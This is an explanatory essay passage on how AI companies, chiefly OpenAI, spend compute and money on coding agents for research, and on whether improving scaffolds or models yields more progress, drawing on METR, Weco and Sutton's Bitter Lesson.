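Epoch AI estimates that experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. Experiments also made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. Better coding agents lower the cost of writing experiments but not of running them.

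OpenAI is quickly moving computing power towards agents. Its *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, while its agents' total token use grew only about 22-fold. A shift to larger models, which need more computation per token, could explain part of the gap, and the two figures may not cover the same teams. OpenAI warns that such figures don't measure research progress.

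The company said how much the share had grown but not how large it was, and the size matters much more. A 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided as one of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could clear up.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median agent user in its research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. METR assumes that a junior AI researcher costs $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At these rates, the median user's agents cost about half as much as a junior researcher, and agent use at the 90th percentile costs about as much as six. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than its prices.

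For this money, the organisation gets 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Much of the agents' work still needs supervision. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. The spending itself shows only that OpenAI expects a large return.

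### Better scaffolds or better models

In the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a problem into a system. This helps until a more general method that uses more computing power overtakes it. Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. If the argument applies to tools, money spent on hand-built scaffolds would be better spent on training the next model.

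METR's experiment suggests that better models have mattered more than better tools. It gave every model the same tools, yet the older ones achieved nothing and the newer ones found real improvements. METR also doubts that a more efficient scaffold would have raised the largest speed-up much. In OpenAI's own tests of AI research skills, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% overall, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. On programming tasks, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 improved results more than any change of scaffold did for the newer models.

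Improving the scaffold can return more than paying for a better model. At the fixed budgets in Weco's experiment, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat the more expensive models the company tried, while rewriting the scaffold raised the score considerably. *Recursive self-improvement*, the blog post that reports Karpathy's results, also describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 improving the scaffold for Kimi K3. The model then solved 79 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 69. That score of 89% matches the one OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agent may have fitted the scaffold to those particular tasks. On HarnessOpt-Bench, which scores scaffold changes on hidden tasks, the gains varied sharply between models and tasks.

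Sutton's argument also applies only to building in human knowledge, not to tools in general. The essay recommends two general methods, search and learning, and AlphaEvolve, autoresearch and AIDE² all use search to replace some of the design work that people used to do. People still have to supply a reliable way to score the results. OpenAI, for example, invested heavily in software that checks whether the kernels its model writes are correct. That software stays useful as the model improves, because a better model writes more kernels that need checking.
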